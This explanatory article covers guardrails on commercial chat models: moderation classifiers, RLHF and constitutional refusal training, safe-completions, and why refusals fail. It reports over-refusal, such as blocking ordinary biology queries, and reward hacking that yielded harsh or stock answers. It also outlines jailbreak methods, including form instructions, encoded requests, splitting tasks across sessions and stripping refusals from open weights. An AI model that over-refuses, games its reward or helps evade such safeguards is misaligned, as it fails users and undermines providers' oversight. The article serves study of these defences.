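# Moderation classifiers and human-feedback training as guardrails for commercial chat models, and where they fail

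## The two guardrails and the path of a message

Companies that sell access to chat models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, set a usage policy, which is a set of written rules on what the model may and may not help with. A guardrail is any technical measure for keeping the model's behaviour within that policy. Providers rely mainly on two. Refusal training teaches the chat model itself to decline requests that break the policy. It mainly uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. A moderation classifier is a separate model that labels messages and answers as allowed or disallowed, so that the provider's software can block the disallowed ones.

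A chat model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The provider of a proprietary model keeps that file on its own servers. People reach the model through a website or an app, and businesses through a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send requests. In each case, the provider's computers receive the text and send back the answer, so the provider can inspect, block and log each request and close the account behind it. Developers of open-weight models, who publish the file for anyone to download, give up these controls. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals from open-weight models. Whoever runs such a model can also switch off the classifiers around it, and the developer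 cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

### Two requests, from user to answer

Suppose one user pastes in blood test results and asks what a high reading means, and another asks for working ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key. The first request is harmless. Anthropic classes the second as a prohibited use, a category for uses that help attackers far more than defenders. "Dual-use" work falls between these extremes. Probing a company's network for weaknesses, for example, is legitimate or criminal depending on who does it and with whose permission.

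Each message first goes to an input classifier, which reads only the prompt and estimates how likely it is to be disallowed, commonly as a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold the provider has set beforehand, the software blocks the message or sends it to a closer check, and no employee reads it at that moment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a first check that only sorts by topic. A fast classifier marks content related to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity and passes it to a second model called a safety reasoner. The classifier might well mark the blood test as biology, and it should certainly mark the ransomware request as cybersecurity. Neither user notices anything yet. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a comparable arrangement for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, in which a probe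 runs on every request and passes on whatever it flags. A probe is a small classifier that reads the chat model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text.

Some systems act on the flag before the main model has answered. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic explained at the launch that when a classifier flagged a request, the system would hand it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user, which is called a fallback. The user with the blood test still gets an answer, from a somewhat weaker model. The user who wants ransomware gets a model trained to refuse such requests, which also lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

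If a request reaches the main model, the response depends on the model's weights. Training has made the model likely to explain the blood test and to refuse the ransomware request. It writes a refusal in its own words, like any other answer, and may offer permissible help, such as advice on protecting files. The provider can also change which requests the model refuses. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more conservative setting, under which the model refuses a wider range of dual-use requests, and applies it to accounts that the company considers higher-risk.

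The answer then goes through its own check. An output classifier reads only the answer, while an exchange classifier also reads the prompt, which helps when an answer looks harmless without the question. On Astra, the safety reasoner assigns the answer to a threat category, or to none, and blocks it if the category is high-risk. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that reads the model's activations while it is still writing. If they suggest harmful content is about to appear, the system pauses the text on the user's screen and a separate check examines it. The user with the blood test would at worst notice a pause. If the model had started to comply with the ransomware request, the other user would see the answer stop.

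For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two do not make the same mistakes. If one attack in ten gets past the model, one in ten gets past the classifiers, and the two failures are independent, then one attack in a hundred gets past both. If the attacks that get past the model also get past the classifiers, one in ten gets past both.

Human reviewers get involved only afterwards, if at all. OpenAI sends accounts that cross certain risk levels to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a manual one, and may then restrict, suspend or ban them. A business that serves many customers through the API can attach an identifier to each one, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the business. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests.

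Providers do not always tell users that a guardrail has acted. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with one hidden measure, which targeted requests for help building frontier AI models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying that the system would quietly make the answers less effective, for instance by modifying the prompt, rather than switch models. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the measure visible, as the developer Simon Willison noted on his weblog.

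### Errors, thresholds and jailbreaks

A classifier can block a harmless message (a false positive) or let a disallowed one through (a false negative). Suppose it scores the blood test message at 0.3 and a disguised request for ransomware at 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 sorts both correctly, but at 0.7 the ransomware request would get through, and at 0.2 the classifier would block the blood test message. If a better disguise lowered the ransomware request's score to 0.25, below that of the blood test message, no threshold would sort both correctly, and only a better classifier would help.

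The blood test is a realistic false positive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. An August update unblocked everyday tasks, including interpreting lab results. Over-refusal is a broader term for any case in which the system declines or blocks a request that the usage policy allows, whether the classifier or the chat model is responsible.

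A jailbreak is an input that makes a guarded model give help its usage policy forbids. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, state the condition formally. Let P be the prompt, R the model's answer and G the harmful objective, and let JUDGE(R, G) be true when the answer meets that objective. Against a system that checks both the prompt and the answer, an attack succeeds only if

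allow(P) and allow(R) and JUDGE(R, G) = true.

The classifiers affect the first two terms, and refusal training affects the third, since a refusal does not meet the attacker's objective. An attacker needs all three at once, so a prompt that gets past every classifier still fails if the model refuses.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain a disallowed answer, as judged by a stated grader. The rate means little unless readers know what the testers attacked. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreak prompts, an attack success rate of 8.5%. But it tested the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in use. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues track a separate "pass guardrail rate", the share of attacks that the guardrail wrongly lets through.

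The number of attempts matters just as much. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). OpenAI therefore counts a model as successful over n attempts only if it withstands all n, in its tests with attackers that adjust their approach over several turns.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. The UK AI Security Institute had found at least one in every system it had tested by the time of its report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) contrasts these with narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and minor ones, which unlock only requests that the classifier blocks out of caution.

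That distinction became a government matter in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. The company classed the jailbreak as minor because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that judgment, and the industry had no agreed severity scale for checking it.

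Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, though the two often go by the same name. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's request. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and wants the forbidden answer. The terms are not settled. OpenAI calls planted instructions "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the instructions of OpenAI or of the business that built the application. It tests both separately from jailbreaks. A defence against planted text does little about a user who openly asks for ransomware.

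### What the attacker can see and do

Someone attacking a hosted model has what security researchers call black-box access. They can send text, and usually images and files, and see the response, which may be an answer, a refusal, a fallback notice or a block. They cannot see the weights, the activations or the classifier's score, so they cannot simply calculate which change to a prompt would bring the score under the threshold.

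OpenAI gave the people testing its system information that ordinary users don't get. Its internal red-teamers, people authorised to break the system to find its weaknesses, could read the internal safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering). OpenAI says this made jailbreaks easier to discover than from the model's answers alone. Four outside firms had what OpenAI calls grey-box access, which showed them the stage at which the system had blocked an attempt.

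The outsider can still try again. Every block reveals a little information, and a visible fallback reveals more than a vague refusal because it shows that a classifier fired, so openness towards honest users also helps dishonest ones. Attackers can also practise on a downloaded model, where nobody monitors them, since some of the optimised prompts that Wang and colleagues review transfer from one model to another. Or they can avoid asking for anything forbidden. OpenAI's threat model includes users who split a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products. A check on a single message has little to detect in that case, which is one reason providers keep logs and judge accounts as well as messages. Repeated attempts are riskier on a hosted service than on a private computer because failures leave a record, and enough of them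 can get the account closed.

### From comment filters to layered systems

Automated moderation is older than chat models. Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017, scores online comments for qualities such as toxicity, insult and threat, so that a website can hide high-scoring comments or send them to a moderator. The two guardrails took their present form in 2022. Early that year, OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions. In August it released its moderation endpoint, which returns a probability for each of several categories of harmful text, including hate, self-harm and violence. ChatGPT, trained with the same method as InstructGPT, followed in November.

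Tools of this kind were poorly suited to conversation. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023) pointed out that none of them distinguished the risks in users' prompts from the risks in models' answers, although users mostly seek information and models mostly supply it. Each tool also enforced one fixed policy and ran on a small model with limited understanding. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023 as an alternative. It is a language model of seven billion parameters, retrained as a classifier, that takes the policy as part of its input and judges prompts and answers as separate tasks.

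By 2025 several companies were layering such measures. Anthropic deployed Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained from written rules to block help with weapons, and OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", a new approach to safety training, with GPT-5 that August. The systems of 2026 go further because the models can do more damage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of misuse as successive layers, and warns that the added checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work. Strictness now also depends on the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give vetted security researchers and biologists help that other users of the same model, or a closely related one, cannot get.

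## Training a model to refuse with human feedback

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, teaches it to predict the next word of text from the internet, so a model at that stage continues whatever text it receives. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments of the same kind. InstructGPT, the version OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), wrote the story. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Refusal training later grew out of this method, although the researchers did not use it to teach refusals.

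### Demonstrations and rankings

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to label data. Candidates first took a test of whether they flagged the same toxic, sexual or violent text as the researchers and how well they answered sensitive prompts. Most of the prompts in the data came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Over 96% of the data was in English.

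In the first step, the contractors wrote demonstrations, the answers they would want the model to give. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these demonstrations, adjusting its weights to make each one more probable. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces a passable assistant. But a demonstration shows the model one good answer without indicating which of two flawed answers is worse.

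In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them written by the supervised model. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons, minus any ties. OpenAI used the comparisons to train the reward model, a six-billion-parameter language model whose last layer outputs a single score instead of a prediction of the next word.

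Training minimises a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the scores fit the human choices. For one comparison it is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the answer that lost, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference between two answers' scores into the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first answer. The logarithm is natural.

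Suppose the reward model gives the contractor's preferred answer 2.0 and the other answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the preferred answer gets a probability of σ(1.5) = 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the preferred answer would get a probability of only 0.18, and the loss would be 1.70. The correction would also be larger, because the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has a size of 0.82 when the order is wrong, about four and a half times the 0.18 when it is right.

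The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 12.0 and 10.5 give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. OpenAI therefore shifts the scale after training so that the contractors' own demonstrations average zero. For each prompt, it averages the loss across all the pairs and processes them together. When the researchers instead shuffled pairs from different prompts into a single data set, the reward model overfitted, memorising its training examples and doing worse on new ones.

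Pairs of contractors chose the same answer about 73% of the time. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors who had supplied its training data and 69.6% of those made by other contractors.

### Reinforcement learning against the score

The third step needs no new human judgements. The model receives one of about 31,000 customer prompts and writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, with a limit on how far each update can move the model. OpenAI ran 256,000 of these rounds. The quantity that training maximises is

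objective = E[r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log π_RL(z)].

E stands for an average. The first average is over prompts x and the model's answers y, and the second is over passages z from the pretraining text. π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_SFT(y | x) is the same probability for the supervised model from the first step. The constants β and γ set the strength of the two added terms. OpenAI used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8.

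The term with β is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If training has made each token (a word or piece of a word) in a 100-token answer twice as probable as before, the logarithm of the ratio is 100 × log 2, or about 69, and the penalty is 0.02 × 69, or about 1.4. That would nearly cancel the 1.5-point difference between the two answers in the example above. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the contractors' rankings, and reinforcement learning is good at finding text that scores high without being better. The reward model's scores are least reliable for answers unlike any the contractors ranked.

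The pretraining term, weighted by γ, rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Without it, RLHF made the model worse at reading comprehension and translation. Adding the term reversed most of this decline, but raising β to a hundred times its usual value did not fix it.

The whole procedure took relatively little computing. Its third step used 60 petaflop/s-days on the largest model, against 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 at the same size, 175 billion parameters, 85% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should draw only on supplied text, InstructGPT made things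 up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had much the same preferences.

### What InstructGPT did with harmful requests

These results concern how well the model does what people ask, which was also the priority when contractors labelled the training data. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The reward model had therefore learned a different standard from the one the researchers used to judge the finished model.

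Ouyang and colleagues did this knowingly. They wrote that refusals would require difficult design decisions, because the right amount of refusing depends on the application. Someone who asks for toxic text may be building a filter to detect it. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would over-generalise and turn down innocuous requests. Early in the project, contractors marked whether each answer was potentially harmful, but OpenAI dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how people would use the text. OpenAI replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Ordinary customers' prompts produced too few such answers to reveal significant differences between the models.

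The toxicity test is more informative. The researchers had each model complete 5,000 sentence openings from a public collection called RealToxicityPrompts and scored the results with the comment-scoring tool Perspective API. They ran the test with three different instructions. These are the average toxicity scores for the models with 175 billion parameters, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Instruction to the model | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
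|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. It was less toxic when the researchers asked for respectful output and much more toxic when they asked for offensive output. The effect was larger at six billion parameters, where the toxicity score under the offensive instruction rose from 0.261 to 0.512. These results are consistent with a model that has become better at following instructions of any kind.

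The InstructGPT researchers wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that, in most cases, they followed instructions even when doing so could lead to real harm. A user who asked for ransomware would probably have received InstructGPT's best attempt. To prevent misuse, the researchers pointed to a provider's controls over its API, and they left refusals to later versions.

The original method was barely a safety measure, because it trains a model to do more of whatever the rankings reward, and these rankings mainly rewarded helpfulness. To make a model refuse, developers had to change the source of the reward, but they could keep most of the rest of the method.

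### Rewarding harmlessness

Anthropic added the missing signal a month later, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers talked with models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two possible answers at every turn. In some conversations, they asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful answer. In others, they tried to provoke harmful answers, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful one, which training then treated as the worse answer. The first batch contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and its researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

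The reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, converts score differences into probabilities with the same function σ as OpenAI's. When the researchers trained it mainly on one kind of comparison, it did much worse than chance on the other, because a helpful answer is often the worst response to a harmful request and a refusal is usually the worst response to an ordinary question. A preference model trained on both kinds learned to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning with this model produced an assistant that remained very helpful and was far harder for crowdworkers to provoke than one trained for helpfulness alone.

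Many early models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to harmlessness being easier to learn than helpfulness. A model can score well on a harmful prompt just by recognising it and replying that it can't answer, whereas being helpful takes knowledge and skill. Training therefore pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness was still improving slowly.

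The way Anthropic collected the data made this worse. Workers always picked the more harmful answer, so the conversations got steadily worse and the data contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request. The researchers wanted the model to behave like a "hostage negotiator" who explains the problem and tries to talk the user out of it. From the comparisons, the model learned what to avoid but not how to reply like this. Anthropic partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement-learning step.

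*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of open-weight models, describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons of its own for the two. It trained the safety model on its safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with helpfulness data making up about a tenth of the mixture. A single reward model has to learn when a refusal is better than an answer. Using two gives each a simpler judgement to make but moves the difficulty to the step that combines their scores. Meta still had to guard against the weakness that OpenAI's drift penalty addresses, in which the chat model exploits flaws in the reward and raises its score while performing worse.

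### Written principles in place of harm labels

Human labels for harm are slow to collect and unpleasant to produce, and a developer who changes the policy needs new ones. They are also hard to inspect, since nobody can read tens of thousands of choices and work out the rule behind them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harm with the judgements of a language model that applies written principles. Anthropic calls the list of principles a constitution. The one used in this experiment had 16 principles, which the researchers say they chose in an ad hoc way. Under one of them, the model judges which answer is less harmful by choosing the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give.

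The first stage produces demonstrations, starting with a model trained only to be helpful, much as InstructGPT was, which readily answers harmful prompts. The researchers ask it to criticise its own answer against a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model suggests an app. Its critique identifies breaking into the wifi as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and the revised answer advises against it for those reasons. Anthropic generated four revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts and trained a fresh model to imitate them. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were still generally less harmful.

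In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to a harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model compares them in a multiple-choice question that includes one of the principles. The probabilities it assigns to options A and B become the label. If it assigns 0.8 to A, a preference model learns to predict 0.8 rather than 1, which worked much better than recording only which answer won. Anthropic trained the preference model on about 183,000 of these labels and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as before.

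Crowdworkers then compared the models in conversation. At a given level of helpfulness, the constitutional models were less harmful than models trained on human labels for both qualities, and they were almost never evasive. The test favoured them, because Anthropic told the evaluators to prefer the answer that explained its objection when two answers were equally harmless. The workers who made the older comparisons had not received that instruction and had often rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving better instructions to the person or model judging the answers.

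Models trained on written principles could still learn to raise their scores without improving their answers. When Anthropic trained the models for too long, they became harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers.

### Rules that a grader can check

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves most of the decision to the model that applies it. A company with a detailed usage policy wants more control, including over the style of a refusal. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's attempt to get that control, which began with a failure of human labelling. In one experiment, some annotators ranking answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries. To correct such a preference, the company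 would have to relabel the data.

OpenAI's policy for the experiment sorts requests by the response they should get. Some call for a hard refusal, with a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Others, including requests for methods of self-harm, call for a soft refusal that acknowledges the user's emotional state. The model should comply with the rest, including requests that only look dangerous, such as one to classify hateful text. The researchers then broke the desired behaviour down into propositions, which are true or false statements about an answer, such as that it contains an apology, refuses, judges the user, or provides some of what the user asked for. A grader language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true.

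These probabilities go into the reward directly:

R_total = R_rm + Σ w_i φ_i.

R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ_i is a feature of the answer, such as the probability that it judges the user, and each w_i is a weight, which OpenAI fits so that good answers rank above bad ones. Suppose that the helpfulness model gives 1.5 to working ransomware and −0.5 to any refusal, and that the weights for this kind of request are +2 for refusing, −1 for judging the user and −4 for complying. A polite refusal then totals 1.5, a refusal that judges the user totals 0.5, and the ransomware totals −2.5. If OpenAI later decides that judging the user is worse than it had thought, it can change the rules and refit the weights without hiring anyone to relabel conversations.

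The method needed only 518 hand-labelled answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. However, it depends heavily on the quality of the grader. The largest grader OpenAI tried judged the propositions correctly 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest 43.8%. OpenAI also used a moderation model to find the safety-related prompts for training. A request that a moderation classifier fails to recognise can therefore be missing from the refusal training too, so both guardrails can fail on the same requests.

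Mu and colleagues measured the outcome with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of safety and usefulness, which is high only if both are high. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, the one trained for helpfulness alone scored 95.8, and the one trained on human safety labels scored 91.7. A score of 95.8 requires about 92% or more on both parts, so the helpfulness-only model handled most unsafe prompts acceptably even without safety rewards. The model trained on human safety labels scored lowest because it refused too much. The model trained with rule-based rewards was about as safe and refused far fewer harmless requests.

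### Reasoning over the policy

In all these methods, the policy shapes the reward, but the model can learn the rules from the scores its answers receive without seeing the policy's text. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches the model that text and trains it to reason about it in a chain of thought before answering. OpenAI used this method for o1 and o3.

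Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) outline the procedure in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt, the relevant part of the policy and an instruction to consult it, then records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model learns to recall and apply the rules by itself. Finally, a reinforcement-learning stage rewards the model for refusing or complying correctly.

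A model can apply a rule only if it identifies the rule as relevant. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same information, the electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. One read like an engineering exercise and the other like a request for instructions. The model answered the first in full and refused the second. In the published extracts of its reasoning, it treats the first as a technical calculation and mentions the policy only for the second. Its training had focused on the user's apparent intent, which a user can change by rewording the request.

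### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI introduced safe-completions with GPT-5, an approach that shifts the focus of training mainly to whether the answer itself would do harm. The model learns to choose between three responses. It answers a harmless request in full. If the policy restricts a subject without banning it, the model gives a general answer without operational detail. If it cannot safely give even a partial answer, it declines, explains briefly and offers an alternative.

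The company rewrote part of its policy to match. The old rule required the model to refuse any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new rule, the decision depends on whether the answer would meaningfully lower the barrier to harm. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even information that would otherwise be allowed.

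The reward for each answer is a product,

r = h × s,

where s is a safety score from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy, and h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. An answer can earn helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by giving a reasoned refusal and useful alternatives. Take some invented scores for a borderline request. A complete but dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 earns nothing. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1. An answer that goes slightly too far, with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5, earns 0.45, and a careful general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. The model does best by giving as much help as the policy allows. A bare refusal, the easiest route to a high harmlessness score in Anthropic's early experiments, now earns very little.

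OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with a reasoning model as the grader. It trained two models that differed only in the kind of safety training. The one trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the rest, with a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Its safe responses were also more helpful, and on malicious prompts they scored more than a point higher on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, since a bare refusal gets the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice gets the next one up. The reasoning version of GPT-5 also scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many other ways.

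Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy, and so gave a more independent view, compared answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%, and put a third fewer of its answers in the lowest safety category.

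The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, OpenAI graded 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% of o3's. This follows from a reward that falls with the severity of the violation. The reduction in severity may matter more than the overall failure rate, since a vague answer about a pathogen is much less useful to an attacker than a protocol. However, the main prompt set came from ordinary use, so it can show how the model treats ambiguous questions but is an easier test than an attacker who keeps adjusting a prompt.

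Other developers have moved the same way. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet already described a preference for more helpful answers that comply with the policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) identifies a growing line of research on training models to offer explanations and safer alternatives, partly because training centred on refusals can be shallow and brittle. Its own method keeps the refusal and alters the model's activations as it writes, so that it adds an explanation and something constructive.

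### What the 2026 system cards report

OpenAI still combines the two approaches. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next*, describes its models as "trained to refuse or safely complete some dual-use requests". OpenAI mentions this training because it interferes with tests of the model's abilities. A model that declines a biology question may well be able to answer it, so OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities. The commentary attributes the few large jumps in Astra's scores to this adjustment.

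OpenAI credits new training techniques for Astra's resistance to jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain is large, but a fixed set doesn't measure how the model would fare against new attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at completing unsafe requests safely and refuses fewer harmless ones.

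Anthropic's 2026 results are more mixed, and newer models have not always been safer. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 behaved similarly to earlier models and very rarely over-refused, but did somewhat worse in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely over-refused, but Anthropic reports that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In both cases, Anthropic improved behaviour on claude.ai, its chat website, with a system prompt. The model reads these instructions before the user's first message. Anthropic can change them in minutes without retraining the model, but they protect only the conversations that include them.

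## Why trained refusals give way

Refusal training makes a model likely to decline certain requests, but an unusual prompt or a little further training can undo the effect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the reasons are still not well understood. Much of the direct evidence comes from open-weight models, because outside researchers can't examine the weights or training data of commercial ones.

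### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed the two best-known hypotheses for why trained refusals give way. One is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing unlikely text.

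InstructGPT's training objective combines three competing terms: the reward, a penalty for drifting from the original model, and a pretraining term. Wei and colleagues argue that a model trained this way trades safety against the other terms even during safety training. If so, a larger model or more data would not remove the conflict.

Researchers tested 30 attack methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The main test used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. These made the test harder for the attacks because the companies had used such examples in safety training. The researchers labelled the answers by hand and counted an attack as successful if it produced any on-topic answer, whatever the quality. When they sent the requests unaltered, GPT-4 complied with 3% and Claude with none.

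Two of the methods added instructions about the form of the answer that made a refusal awkward. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests under the first method and 25% under the second. Compliance fell from 22% to 6% when the researchers substituted a neutral instruction in the first method, and from 25% to zero when they substituted instructions that invited a refusal in the second. These comparisons are good evidence that following instructions can take priority over refusing, although the researchers could not observe the conflict inside the models.

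Developers have since changed the reward, as OpenAI did with safe-completions. But a model still has to judge how much help is safe, and the aims of being helpful and avoiding harm can conflict when it does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, gives an example. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of single harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical detail. In one test, it declined to name an injection dose, then described how to make an injection safer. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, and Anthropic grades them strictly, so the lower figure probably overstates the harm.

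The same model was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when a user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes educational and research framings as competing objectives because they strengthen the model's tendency to be helpful. However, the model's harmless response rate rose to 99.53% with the system prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai.

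### Mismatched generalisation

The other hypothesis in *Jailbroken* is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms that it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues rewrote the harmful requests in a standard encoding for computer data. GPT-4 understood the encoding well enough to comply with 34% of them, and Claude v1.3 with 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear answers to 91% and complied with only 3%, mainly because it couldn't read them.

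Prompts that exploited both causes worked much better, succeeding on up to 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude. For each of the 32 requests, at least one method succeeded against each model. The researchers then tried their three best methods on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

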